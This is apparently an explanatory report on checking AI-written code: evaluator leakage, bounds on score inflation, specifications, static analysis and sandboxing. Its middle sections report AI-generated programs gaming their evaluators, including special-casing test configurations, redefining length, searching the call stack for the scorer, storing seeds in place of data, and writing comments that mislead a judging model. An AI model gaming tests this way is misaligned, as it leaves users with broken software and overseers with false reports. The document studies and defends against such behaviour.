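The effect on performance is less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed the final test with the leak, and eight of nine passed without it. GPT-5.5's Kyber kernel fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68, which suggests that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. But the other two models did better on Kyber without the leak, and with one run per condition, chance could account for much of the difference. The experiment is good evidence of where the branches came from, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how much the leak inflated the results.

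### How feedback lets a search inflate its score

Gallego also proved a bound on how far the score can exceed a program's true average. The bound assumes that the evaluation cases are an independent random sample of the cases that matter, that each case's score lies within a fixed range, and that the search gets information about the sample only through the evaluator's feedback. With high probability, the excess is then at most proportional to the square root of the ratio of total feedback, in bits, to the number of cases. This holds for any search strategy, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit the evaluator.

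The proof extends the standard bound for programs fixed in advance to programs that a search writes in response to feedback. Once the model's random choices are fixed, a search with *k* bits of feedback can reach at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ different programs. In principle, someone could list them all before drawing the sample, so the standard bound applies to the whole list.

The more feedback an evaluator gives, the more test cases it needs. Suppose a search runs for ten rounds and the evaluator reports only whether each new program beat the old one. The evaluator then needs about 530 cases to give 95% confidence that the score overstates the truth by no more than a tenth of the score's range. Gallego's evaluator instead returned precise speeds for three configurations in every round, which raises the requirement to about 67,000 cases. With only three cases, the bound on the overstatement is wider than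 the entire range of scores and therefore provides no guarantee.

A second theorem shows that the bound can't be made much tighter. It assumes that a program can tell which of several equally common groups a case belongs to, and can do better on some groups at the expense of others. The search can then use simple comparisons to find which groups happen to be over-represented in the sample and favour those, which raises the program's measured score without changing its true average. For 48 cases in 12 groups, six comparisons are enough to inflate the score by an expected 3 points or more on a 100-point scale, if performance can shift by up to 50 points in either direction. In Gallego's simulation, the inflation was about 14 points.

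The theorems apply only loosely to the kernel experiment, because its three search configurations were fixed rather than drawn at random as the theorems assume. Fixed configurations are easier to exploit, since a kernel can identify each one exactly from its input.

### Programs that interfere with the scoring

The kernels exploited the choice of test cases without changing the scoring code, but other searches have produced programs that interfere with the evaluator's measurements. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". Python's built-in length function calls a method defined by the object's type, and a program can define a type whose method returns any number.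 An evaluator that relies on this function can therefore get a false count even though its own code is unchanged.

In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) found a program that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for CloudCast, a task about sending data between cloud services at the lowest cost. The program looked through the call stack, the record of which functions are currently running, for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It then tried to use the functions it found to score possible answers and return the best. A program like this might do well during the search, but its method would fail in deployment, where no evaluator is running.

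Sakarvadia and colleagues found the problem by reading programs. They noticed that genuine solutions peaked at a score of about 0.01 while exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so they discarded everything above 0.015. This filter is easy to apply when the highest score a genuine solution can reach is known, but it misses any exploit that scores below the cutoff. Neither study reports how often its programs interfered with the scoring, so these cases show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

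### Hidden tests on values that a program cannot list

Telling the model not to cheat is the easiest defence, but it did not prevent the sumcheck shortcut. The task description prohibited hard-coding configuration values into the kernel. Opus's kernel met this rule by reading *d* from its input, but then branched on the value.

The held-out configuration worked better, partly because it measured speed. It exposed all 14 of the exploitative or overfitted kernels that Gallego counted as failures, though it missed the four with branches for a leaked test. A final test of correctness alone would have caught only the two kernels with wrong results.

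Gallego recommends hiding a value that a model cannot guess from a short list. Common encryption standards use only a handful of moduli, so a program can have a branch for each. Problem sizes offer far more choice, as long as the hidden size is unusual. Two of the held-out sizes, 192 and 1536, exposed shortcuts because the models had written special code for powers of two, and neither size is one.

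Another of Gallego's theorems supports this advice. If the hidden value comes from a very large set in which no single value is likely, a program can gain almost nothing by naming particular values. The theorem does not cover programs that divide the values into ranges. In a simulation with 25,600 possible values, dividing them into ranges produced more than 40 times as much inflation as naming single values. The theorem also does not cover strategies like Gemini's bucket kernel, which never checked the configuration. Gallego did not compare easily guessed and hard-to-guess values on the same task, so the practical evidence comes from which hidden tests happened to expose a shortcut.

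Household size would be a poor hidden value for the city to use, because a function could easily have a branch for every size from 1 to 12. Applicants with new combinations of income and waiting time would expose a function that had memorised past cases. Applicants from an unusual year would also test its general strategy.

### Critique of the evaluator before the search

A hidden test reveals a shortcut only after the search has used its allotted compute. In the version of AlphaEvolve that Bäuerle and colleagues studied, a language model checks the problem description, starting program and evaluator before the search begins, looking for patterns that have led to reward hacking in the past. Users can also run the evaluator on a small scale and look at the output.

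The mathematicians found the critique helpful, and Bäuerle and colleagues describe it as effective at spotting common problems. But Bäuerle and colleagues did not measure how many gaps it found or missed, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their tools is limited. Reward hacking remained common during the searches. One participant said that when a search seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Users typically ran a short search, looked for exploits, repaired the evaluator and started again. The critique relies on a list of known patterns, so it is least likely to help with a new pattern.

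### A second model that inspects candidates

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, added an inspector to their search system, Vesper. After the evaluator scores a program, a second language model reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The system does not use flagged programs as parents for new programs. Ishibashi and colleagues tested it on the circle-packing problem, with two runs of each arrangement.

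When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the inspector flagged 7.8% of them in one arrangement and 16.6% in another, where the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Nobody measured the inspector's accuracy, so these figures could include false alarms and omit real exploits. But scores from runs without an inspector support the difference between the models. The smaller model's best scores were all possible, while the larger model's best score exceeded 10 billion. The best known packings score about 2.636.

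The results do not support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that inspection improved the larger model's search. The best result without the inspector, after discarding impossible scores above 3, was 2.63599 in both arrangements, compared with 2.63599 in one and 2.63110 in the other with the inspector. Inspection also used part of the token budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. For circle packing, a simple limit on the score did as well as the inspector. An inspector could be more useful when nobody knows the highest score a valid program can reach, but this experiment did not test that.

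A search can also exploit the model that judges its output. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described simple code as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. The same precaution would suit an inspector like Vesper's, but it would not help if the inspector failed to recognise an exploit in the code itself. The program containing the exploit would then stay in the pool and could become a parent.

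An evaluator that has worked so far may also fail when the search becomes more capable. Dharna and colleagues give an example from the computer game NetHack, where an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. A new training method achieved a 40% success rate, but the agent was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made nearby monsters look like random characters, and the scoring code counted a success whenever one looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not exposed this flaw.

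## Writing down what the program must and must not do

A gap in an evaluator is easier to spot if someone has already written down, separately from the score, what the program is supposed to do. Without that, it can be unclear whether a behaviour is a fault. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an eight-bit adder, which must return (x + y) mod 256, so 255 + 1 = 0 is correct. In the housing function, the same arithmetic sends someone who has waited more than 21 years to the back of the queue.

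One line can state everything people want from the adder's outputs. But most programs have what Krentsel and colleagues call a requirement gap, a difference between what people want and what they have written down. This gap can arise through omission, ambiguity, conflict or change, and the city's housing policy could easily have all four problems. The policy might not mention applicants without a postcode, although homeless people are likely to apply. "Months waiting" could mean the time since someone's first application or since their latest renewal. A rule that favours the longest wait can conflict with one that favours the greatest need, and the council may change its mind about either.

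### From possible harms to checkable statements

A practical way to begin is to list the ways in which the program could hurt someone, then write a statement that would rule out each one. Starting from the purpose alone tends to produce statements about ordinary applicants, while the harm may fall on unusual ones. For the housing function, the list might begin like this:

| Possible harm | Kind of statement | Statement |
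|---|---|---|
| The function mistakes yearly income for monthly income | Input condition | Income is in dollars per month, from 0 to 100,000. Household size is from 1 to 20. Months waiting is a whole number from 0 to 1,200. |
| A meaningless priority disrupts the queue | Output condition | The priority is a whole number from 0 to 100. |
| Someone loses their place by waiting | Property that always holds | If two applicants differ only in months waiting, the one who has waited longer never gets the lower priority. |
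| Someone loses their place by becoming poorer | Property that always holds | If two applicants differ only in income, the poorer one never gets the lower priority. |
| The nightly ranking never finishes, so aid stops | Resource limit | The function ranks 50,000 applicants within ten minutes, using at most 1 GB of memory. |
| The system drops a homeless applicant who has no postcode | Behaviour on bad input | A missing postcode does not prevent ranking. Any other missing or out-of-range value sends the application to an officer. |
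| Applicants' details leak | Prohibition | The function opens no files or network connections. |

The rule about waiting can also take a mathematical form. Let f(i, h, w, p) be the priority of an applicant with income i, household size h, w months of waiting and postcode p. For all allowed inputs with v ≤ w, the rule requires

f(i, h, v, p) ≤ f(i, h, w, p).

The rule compares two outputs, so no single output can break it. The function with the eight-bit counter breaks it at v = 255 and w = 256 if waiting time affects the score.

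The input condition matters just as much. If the city had allowed only waits of 0 to 255 months, the faulty function would have satisfied the rule, and the specification would not have covered the applicants it harms. The rule on bad input therefore has to cover everything the input condition excludes.

A specification that sets a resource limit can omit requirements that seem too obvious to write down. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build key-value stores, which are databases that save and retrieve each value by its key. For one store, they specified a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's first viable version used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of evaluation. After the researchers added a line about headroom to the specification, the same agent left roughly 15% of the memory free.

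### Specifications that accept wrong programs

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program could satisfy it by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A verifier would also accept a proof that this program is correct, since it compares the program only with the specification. The specification should also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the condition on repeats, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

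Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) write in *VeriContest* that a specification should be sound, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, and complete, meaning that only correct programs do. For a sorting program, the specification "the output is in order" is sound but incomplete.

A one-line check can be both incomplete and unsound. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote a check requiring that, if the function returns true, the list contain two unequal numbers closer than the threshold. The check is incomplete because a function that always returns false passes it. It is also unsound because it rejects some correct answers. For the list 2, 2 and any positive threshold,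 the function should return true, but the check rejects that answer because the two numbers are equal.

The housing table is also incomplete. A function that gives everyone a priority of 50 could satisfy every row, since it never ranks an applicant lower for having waited longer or earning less. The city needs at least one statement that rules out giving everyone the same priority, for instance that an applicant with no income must rank above an otherwise identical applicant who earns $5,000 a month.

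### A database that passed its tests without storing the data

In the project that produced the 8 GB store, Liu and colleagues ran a system called Jitskit, in which agents design, write and test a key-value store, then revise it to handle more requests per second. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed on one workload jumped about sixfold. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who looked through the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handled reads.

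The agent had worked out that the benchmark computes each test value from its key and a small seed. Its store kept only the 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read, which let the whole workload fit in memory. The recomputed bytes matched what the benchmark had written, so the store passed the correctness checks. A customer's photographs or addresses cannot be recomputed from a seed, so the store would have lost them.

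Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom worked on Jitskit, say the shortcut arose because nobody had written that the store must preserve arbitrary values and because the test values were predictable. The first explanation is debatable, because the specification did say that a read returns the last value written. If that rule applies to every value a client could write, it already forbids the shortcut, so what the specification left out was the range of inputs the rule covers. Liu and colleagues recommend putting hidden randomness into the test values and adding checks that restart the store or put its memory under pressure.

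In another run by Liu and colleagues, the agent used each key directly as a position in a table, which worked because the keys in the test data were densely packed whole numbers. With most real keys, entries would have collided and the store would have returned wrong data. They note that if the real keys did have that form, the specification should state this input condition, which would make the same code a legitimate optimization.

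### Deciding whether an output is right

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right for a given input. Many systems have no easy-to-use oracle, and the only way to check an output is to do the system's work again, by hand or through laborious judgement. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes this as the oracle problem, which software engineers have studied for decades.

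A short program can serve as an oracle for sorting by comparing the output with the input. The housing function has no oracle for its exact output, because nobody knows whether a particular family should get 62 or 64. The city's past decisions can only be used to check whether the function matches what its officers did. The rule about waiting avoids part of this problem, because we can check it by comparing two outputs without knowing the right value for either.

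Some older test generators treat the program's current behaviour as correct, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains. Their tests can reveal that a later edit changed that behaviour, but not that the program was wrong from the start.

### Code, tests and specification from one model

Language models can write tests from the request instead, but if the same model has already written faulty code, its tests tend to repeat the fault. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models on three sets of Python tasks. They collected programs that ran but gave wrong answers, and for each task kept the one whose fault was hardest to expose. Tests that a model wrote before any code existed detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking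 the model to reason step by step made no difference. They suggest that detection drops because a model predicts each new token from everything in its context, including its own mistake.

Other evidence also supports hiding the code from the model. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models written requirements for ten real bugs in Java code, without the code. The test oracles the models wrote matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program's behaviour. But people had written those requirements by looking at how each bug was fixed, so the requirements already covered the behaviour at issue.

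Hiding the code cannot help when the request itself can be misread. Suppose a model takes "months waiting" to mean months since the latest renewal. It writes code, tests and a specification that all reset the count whenever someone renews, so every check passes and people who renew on time lose their place. Even tests written before the code missed three quarters of the faults in the experiment. Shared misreadings may explain some of that, though the faults were also chosen to be hard to find. Somebody has to ask the housing office what it meant, because adding reviewers does not solve the problem if they all work from the same documents, as Krentsel and colleagues argue.

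### Testing the specification itself

A specification can contain mistakes, and engineers can test it much as they test a program. Xie and colleagues did this for VeriContest, a collection of 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a specification, a program written in Rust and a proof.

1. They ran each correct program on many valid inputs and saved its outputs, about 246 per problem on average. A sound specification must accept all of these.
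2. They produced wrong outputs for the same inputs, partly by running deliberately broken versions of the program and partly by altering the correct outputs. They aimed for ten times as many of these. A complete specification must reject them all.
3. A tool called Post2Exe translated the output conditions into a program that could be run on both sets.

In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification accepted the altered answer [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be either −1 or at least 0. The check found 60 incomplete output conditions in all, even though human experts had already reviewed the specifications for completeness. Post2Exe could translate only 85% of the output conditions, and people reviewed the others by hand.

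In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) restated the specifications in another form and reused these test cases to validate them. The cases could validate 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications. An agent reviewed 209 of the others and found none wrong or weakened, but its review is weaker evidence than running the test cases.

The city has no set of correct outputs, but it can test its specification with small invented rankings. If priority falls from 70 to 12 as the wait rises from 255 to 256 months, the specification must reject the result. It must also reject a ranking that gives everyone 50, a test that would have exposed the gap in the table. The method depends on someone thinking of the relevant errors. If every incorrect ranking they invent involves waiting time, an omission about household size will go undetected.

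People can miss errors in a specification when they check it by reading. Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers whether output conditions written by older GPT models matched short functions. The programmers judged 74% of the correct conditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations made the programmers less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

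Amster and colleagues use plain English to check whether a specification matches the original request. In their tool, claimcheck, one model translates the specification into English without access to the request. A second model then compares the translation with the request, without access to the specification. In one example, the program was supposed to remove the first item of a list, but the translation described a result containing everything except the last item, and the second model detected the mismatch. The average of claimcheck's accuracy on faithful specifications and its accuracy on defective ones was 88 to 93% in four formal languages, compared with 80 to 84% for a model given both the request and the specification. When claimcheck's second model was also given the specification, this advantage nearly vanished for the strongest model tested.

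### How well models write specifications

Xie and colleagues also asked ten models to write code and specifications from the same problem descriptions, with one attempt at each. To count as correct, a specification had to allow exactly the right inputs, accept the correct outputs and reject the altered ones. These are four of the results:

| Model | Correct code | Correct specification |
|---|---|---|
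| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% |

Xie and colleagues suggest that models are trained on far fewer formal specifications than programs. The figures date from May 2026 and may understate what current models can do. Every model in the table did badly on the benchmark's proof task, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 has solved it.

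Better command of the formal language does not guarantee a more faithful specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement and an incorrect program. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program does not meet the requirement. GPT-5.5's specifications failed verification more often than those of the other two models, but only about a third of the failing ones were correct. Many of the rest failed for unrelated reasons, such as a mistake in the specification's meaning, so a failed verification is poor evidence that the specification caught the bug.

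### Requirements that people have to settle

Some requirements have no exact form until somebody makes a choice. "The ranking must finish in a reasonable time" becomes checkable once the city picks ten minutes, and the choice between ten and fifteen matters little. "The ranking must be fair" is harder, because different exact versions of it favour different applicants. The same is true of "greatest need", where someone has to decide how many months of waiting should count for as much as one more child. If nobody does, the search will use whatever weighting best matches the officers' past decisions.

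Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. A contest problem may have one user, but a housing policy has many, and they disagree. An engineer can explain how each option would affect the queue, but has no authority to decide whether a long wait should count for more than a large family. That decision belongs to the council or to officials who answer to it, within legal limits that lawyers can explain. Housing officers and applicants are more likely to know of cases the others have overlooked.

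Two recent proposals build this kind of agreement into the work of coding agents. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) proposes that people from several disciplines agree on the intent before an agent builds anything, with rules about when the intent is frozen. In *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype from GitHub Next, a planning tool asks the team questions and records the answers, and two people must approve the result. The parts that the tool can express formally become a specification for a verifier, and tests cover the rest. If the specification contradicts itself, the question goes back to the team.

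Krentsel and colleagues note that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state a general rule. The city could therefore show its decision-makers pairs of invented applicants and ask who should come first. Their answers would supply some of the accepted and rejected rankings needed to test the specification, and their disagreements would show where the policy is still unsettled. Some cases will not fit the four inputs, such as an applicant fleeing a violent partner. For those, the specification can require that an officer be able to overrule the function.

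## Inspecting the code and running it in isolation

Static analysis examines a program's text without executing it, so engineers can look for many faults before an unknown program first runs. It should come before any run because loading a Python file executes the statements at its top level, and installing a package can also execute code. Engineers then run the program for the first time in a sandbox, which limits the damage from whatever the inspection missed. For example, the city's specification prohibits the housing function from opening files or network connections. A reviewer can search the code for these operations, and a sandbox can block any that the reviewer overlooks.

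### What static analysis checks

The simplest checks come with the programming language. A syntax check rejects text that isn't a valid program, and a type check rejects operations on the wrong kind of value, such as adding a postcode to an income. A type check won't catch a yearly income passed to a function that needs a monthly one, since both are numbers, unless the programmer has given them separate types.

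Security scanners use rules to find dangerous code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes three common scanners. Bandit builds a tree of a Python program's structure and runs checks on it, Semgrep looks for code that matches written patterns, and CodeQL stores the program in a database so it can follow data from one function to another.

A data-flow rule specifies where untrusted data enters a program and where it could do harm. Suppose the city's web form inserts an applicant's postcode into a database command. If the scanner finds a path from the form to the command with no step that makes the text safe, it reports a possible SQL injection, a flaw that would let someone read or delete other people's applications by typing database commands into the postcode field.

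A dependency check compares a program's outside libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities. For model-written code, it should also confirm that each library is the intended one, because models sometimes invent package names and attackers can register those names.

The city can be stricter with a small function. Its search could reject every candidate that imports a module outside a short permitted list. This would probably have stopped the CloudCast program that looked through the call stack for the evaluator. But a Python program can assemble the name of a forbidden function while it runs, so the city still needs a sandbox to enforce the rule.

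No rule-based scanner would flag a function that gives people lower priority the longer they wait. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* points out that pattern rules can't detect faulty business logic or missing authorisation checks. Finding these faults requires knowing the policy and who is allowed to do what.

### What a sound analyser guarantees

Some analysers offer a much stronger guarantee than scanners do. An analyser is sound for a type of error if, whenever it reports no errors of that type, no allowed run of the program can contain one. ("Sound" has a different meaning for specifications.) The guarantee depends on the analyser correctly modelling the language, the libraries and the allowed inputs.

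One sound method calculates a range for every variable. For the housing function, it would work like this:

1. The input condition says that months waiting lies between 0 and 1,200.
2. A line of the function stores that number in eight bits, which can hold only 0 to 255.
3. Part of the first range falls outside the second, so the analyser warns of a possible overflow.

The analyser finds the fault without running the function on any applicant. If an engineer changes the variable to sixteen bits, no allowed waiting time can overflow it, and the warning disappears.

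The same method can also warn about correct code. Suppose the function subtracts $500 from the applicant's income, or the whole income if it is less than $500, so the result is never negative. An analyser that tracks only ranges would subtract a deduction between 0 and 500 from an income between 0 and 100,000 and calculate that the result could be as low as −500. A more precise analyser could avoid this false alarm by tracking how the two numbers are related, but that takes more computation. It would still raise false alarms elsewhere, because a theorem of computer science rules out any analyser that always finishes and is right about every program.

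Sound analysers accept false alarms to avoid misses, but most security scanners produce both. Their rules cover only the patterns someone has written down, and they often have to approximate what happens inside a library or in code the program constructs while running. Their designers also leave out some rules that would catch real flaws, because programmers stop reading a tool's warnings if too many are wrong.

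### The trade between false alarms and misses

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, measured both kinds of error. Human reviewers labelled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, an older model, and found 39% vulnerable. The table converts the scanners' reported rates into approximate numbers of programs. The last row is calculated from the other three.

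| A program counts as flagged if | Vulnerable, flagged | Vulnerable, missed | Secure, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 140 | 280 | 70 |
| Semgrep flags it | 230 | 190 | 210 |
| Both flag it | 130 | 290 | 40 |
| Either flags it | 240 | 180 | 240 |

Requiring both scanners to agree cuts the false alarms to 40 but misses more than two thirds of the vulnerable programs. Accepting a warning from either scanner catches more, but half the warnings are wrong and it still misses 180 vulnerable programs. The reviewers looked for only one type of weakness in each program, so some programs they labelled secure may have other flaws.

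Running the code can expose flaws that scanners miss. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested 654 Python files in which the scanners Bandit and Semgrep had found nothing. They used a small language model to suggest possible flaws, write attacks and run them in containers. The attacks confirmed or partly confirmed a flaw in 95 files (14.5%). The files came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code, so the rate for ordinary programs could be much lower.

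Arithmetic errors are especially hard for scanners to detect. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, discuss a common line of C, `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of 4 bytes each. If the computer calculates the size in 32 bits and *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the result should be 2³² + 4 but wraps round to 4. The program then reserves space for only one number and may write about a billion numbers to memory starting there. Blain and Noiseux used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to find inputs that trigger such faults. Six established scanners missed 88 of the 90 flaws the solver identified.

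That comparison probably makes the scanners look worse than they are. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool that did best. Their formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers calculate this size in 64 bits, where the same *n* causes no overflow. On those machines, some of the 88 may not be flaws.

### How often model-written code is insecure

The measured rate of security weaknesses depends heavily on which programs researchers count. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey of 7,703 files attributed to AI in public repositories, of which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. The survey included many files with little opportunity for a security flaw, and the 12.1% leaves out any flaw that the detection method missed.

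Rates are far higher on tasks that researchers choose for their security risks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code that had contained each flaw and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. One task was to write the part of a service that runs a command to attach a disk, where careless handling of the input would let an attacker run other commands. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

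The six agents produced working programs in 73.6 to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced a program that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks, so for every agent, about two thirds or more of the working programs failed the security tests. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, so these results measure how agents handle known traps rather than how much deployed code is vulnerable.

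Sources disagree about whether better models write safer code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* puts the average pass rate on its security tasks at 56% across more than 100 models, and reports that this rate has not changed in four years. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), which compares thirteen models, those that solved more programming problems also had fewer security issues per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.97. Veracode's average can hide progress among the best models, and its highest pass rate was 68%, for GPT-5.5. Even the strongest models in *Beyond Passing Tests* produced correct and secure programs in under 60% of cases on BaxBench, a test of web server code.

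The code that a model reads also affects what it writes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects twice, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was an average of 35.4 percentage points lower. The effect was much smaller for new web applications, where insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4%. Telling agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it. An automated search may have the same problem, because it puts earlier programs into every prompt. A flaw in the seed program could then spread through the population unless the evaluator penalises it.

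An attacker can exploit many of these flaws only if the code uses a database, a file or a password. The housing function just turns four inputs into a number, so most of the flaws are more likely to appear in the web form and database around it, but arithmetic errors can occur in the function itself.

### What human and model reviewers find

Human reviewers can recognise a policy error that no scanner has a rule for, but they miss many flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers reviewed a code change that contained either an SQL injection or a missing check on a quantity. Only 45% found the flaw. They were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the missing check, which is more like the fault in the housing function. Another 14% found the flaw after the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability.

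Reviewers are more likely to find a flaw when they are told what kind to look for. Developers in *Less is More* (2022) were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability if their instructions told them to focus on security. The city should therefore ask a reviewer to check the code against each statement in the city's specification, instead of asking whether the code looks right.

Reviewers also seem to be reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes, so something besides AI authorship must be contributing.

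Language models can review more code than people have time to read. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had already found and fixed. In 40 cases, the model received the code change that had introduced the flaw, and in 49 it could search the repository as it stood just before the fix. The model was not told whether the code contained a flaw. Another model then judged whether acting on the first model's findings would have largely fixed the problem.

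| Reviewing model | Flaws found in code changes | Flaws found in repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Records of the runs explain some of the misses. Opus returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 code changes without opening any files. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter. Sonnet sometimes treated a safeguard on nearby code as covering the code under review. The instructions for reviewing changes also told the models to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, which probably lowered all three scores.

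The samples are small and come from one company, and most differences between the models could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 also judged every model's findings, including its own. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure false alarms, because an unmatched finding might be a real flaw that nobody at Airbnb had reported.

False alarms are a serious problem in other studies. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models often rejected correct programs, and more elaborate instructions made this worse. Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them instructed to argue against the finding, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

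A model can also review its own code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check the vulnerable programs they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Self-review is a useful first pass, but it missed nearly a third of the flaws. It also covers only what the prompt asks about, so a review for security flaws does not check for bias or for the reward hacking that Vesper's inspector was meant to detect.

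### Layers of isolation

A program that has passed inspection may still contain a flaw, so its first run should be in a sandbox. Programs normally open files, use the network or start other programs by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the real kernel a program can reach.

| Method | What it blocks | What users must trust | Main cost |
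|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Runaway use of time, memory and disk | The kernel and the account's file permissions | Almost none |
| Container | Access to files, processes and networks outside the container | The whole host kernel and the container software | Little speed, some care in setting it up |
| System-call filter | Kernel functions that the program does not need | The kernel code behind every permitted call | Working out which calls to permit |
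| gVisor | Most direct contact with the host kernel | gVisor and the few host calls it makes | Slower file and network use, some incompatible programs |
| Small virtual machine | Direct contact with the host kernel | The processor, the virtual machine software and the host code that supports it | Start-up time and memory for a second kernel |
| WebAssembly | Everything except the functions that the host supplies | The WebAssembly runtime and the supplied functions | Recompiling the program, and often some speed |

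Process limits are settings that the kernel applies to a running program. A limit on processor time stops an endless calculation but not a program that sleeps, so the city also needs a limit on elapsed time. These limits do not protect files, so a program can still read anything that its user account can.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, processes and network, and can cap their total resource use. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. The programs inside still call the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or the container software can let them escape the container. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a flaw, since fixed, in runc, the software that starts many containers. The flaw gave a specially made container access to the host's files.

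A system-call filter checks each request a program makes before the kernel acts on it. The standard Linux filter can check the type of call and simple numerical arguments, but it can't read a file name stored in the program's memory. It can therefore block the program from opening any files, but it can't allow one file and block another.

Listing what a program may do is safer than listing what it may not. Rashidi describes a study that tested a related defence, using 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands from public projects. The study found ways around 69 to 98.6% of the lists, depending on the type of bypass.

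gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary process, handles most system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host. A program that mainly calculates loses little speed, while one that constantly opens small files can slow down a lot.

A small virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. Amazon's Firecracker is designed to run such machines and can start one in a fraction of a second. An attacker who took over the kernel inside would still have to break through the virtual machine software or the hardware to reach the host.

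WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a runtime translates for the local processor. Each program gets its own block of memory and can't make system calls. It can only call functions the host provides. This suits the housing function, which needs no outside functions. The runtime must still limit time and memory. If the function is in Python, the city would also have to run a Python interpreter inside WebAssembly, and some libraries might not work.

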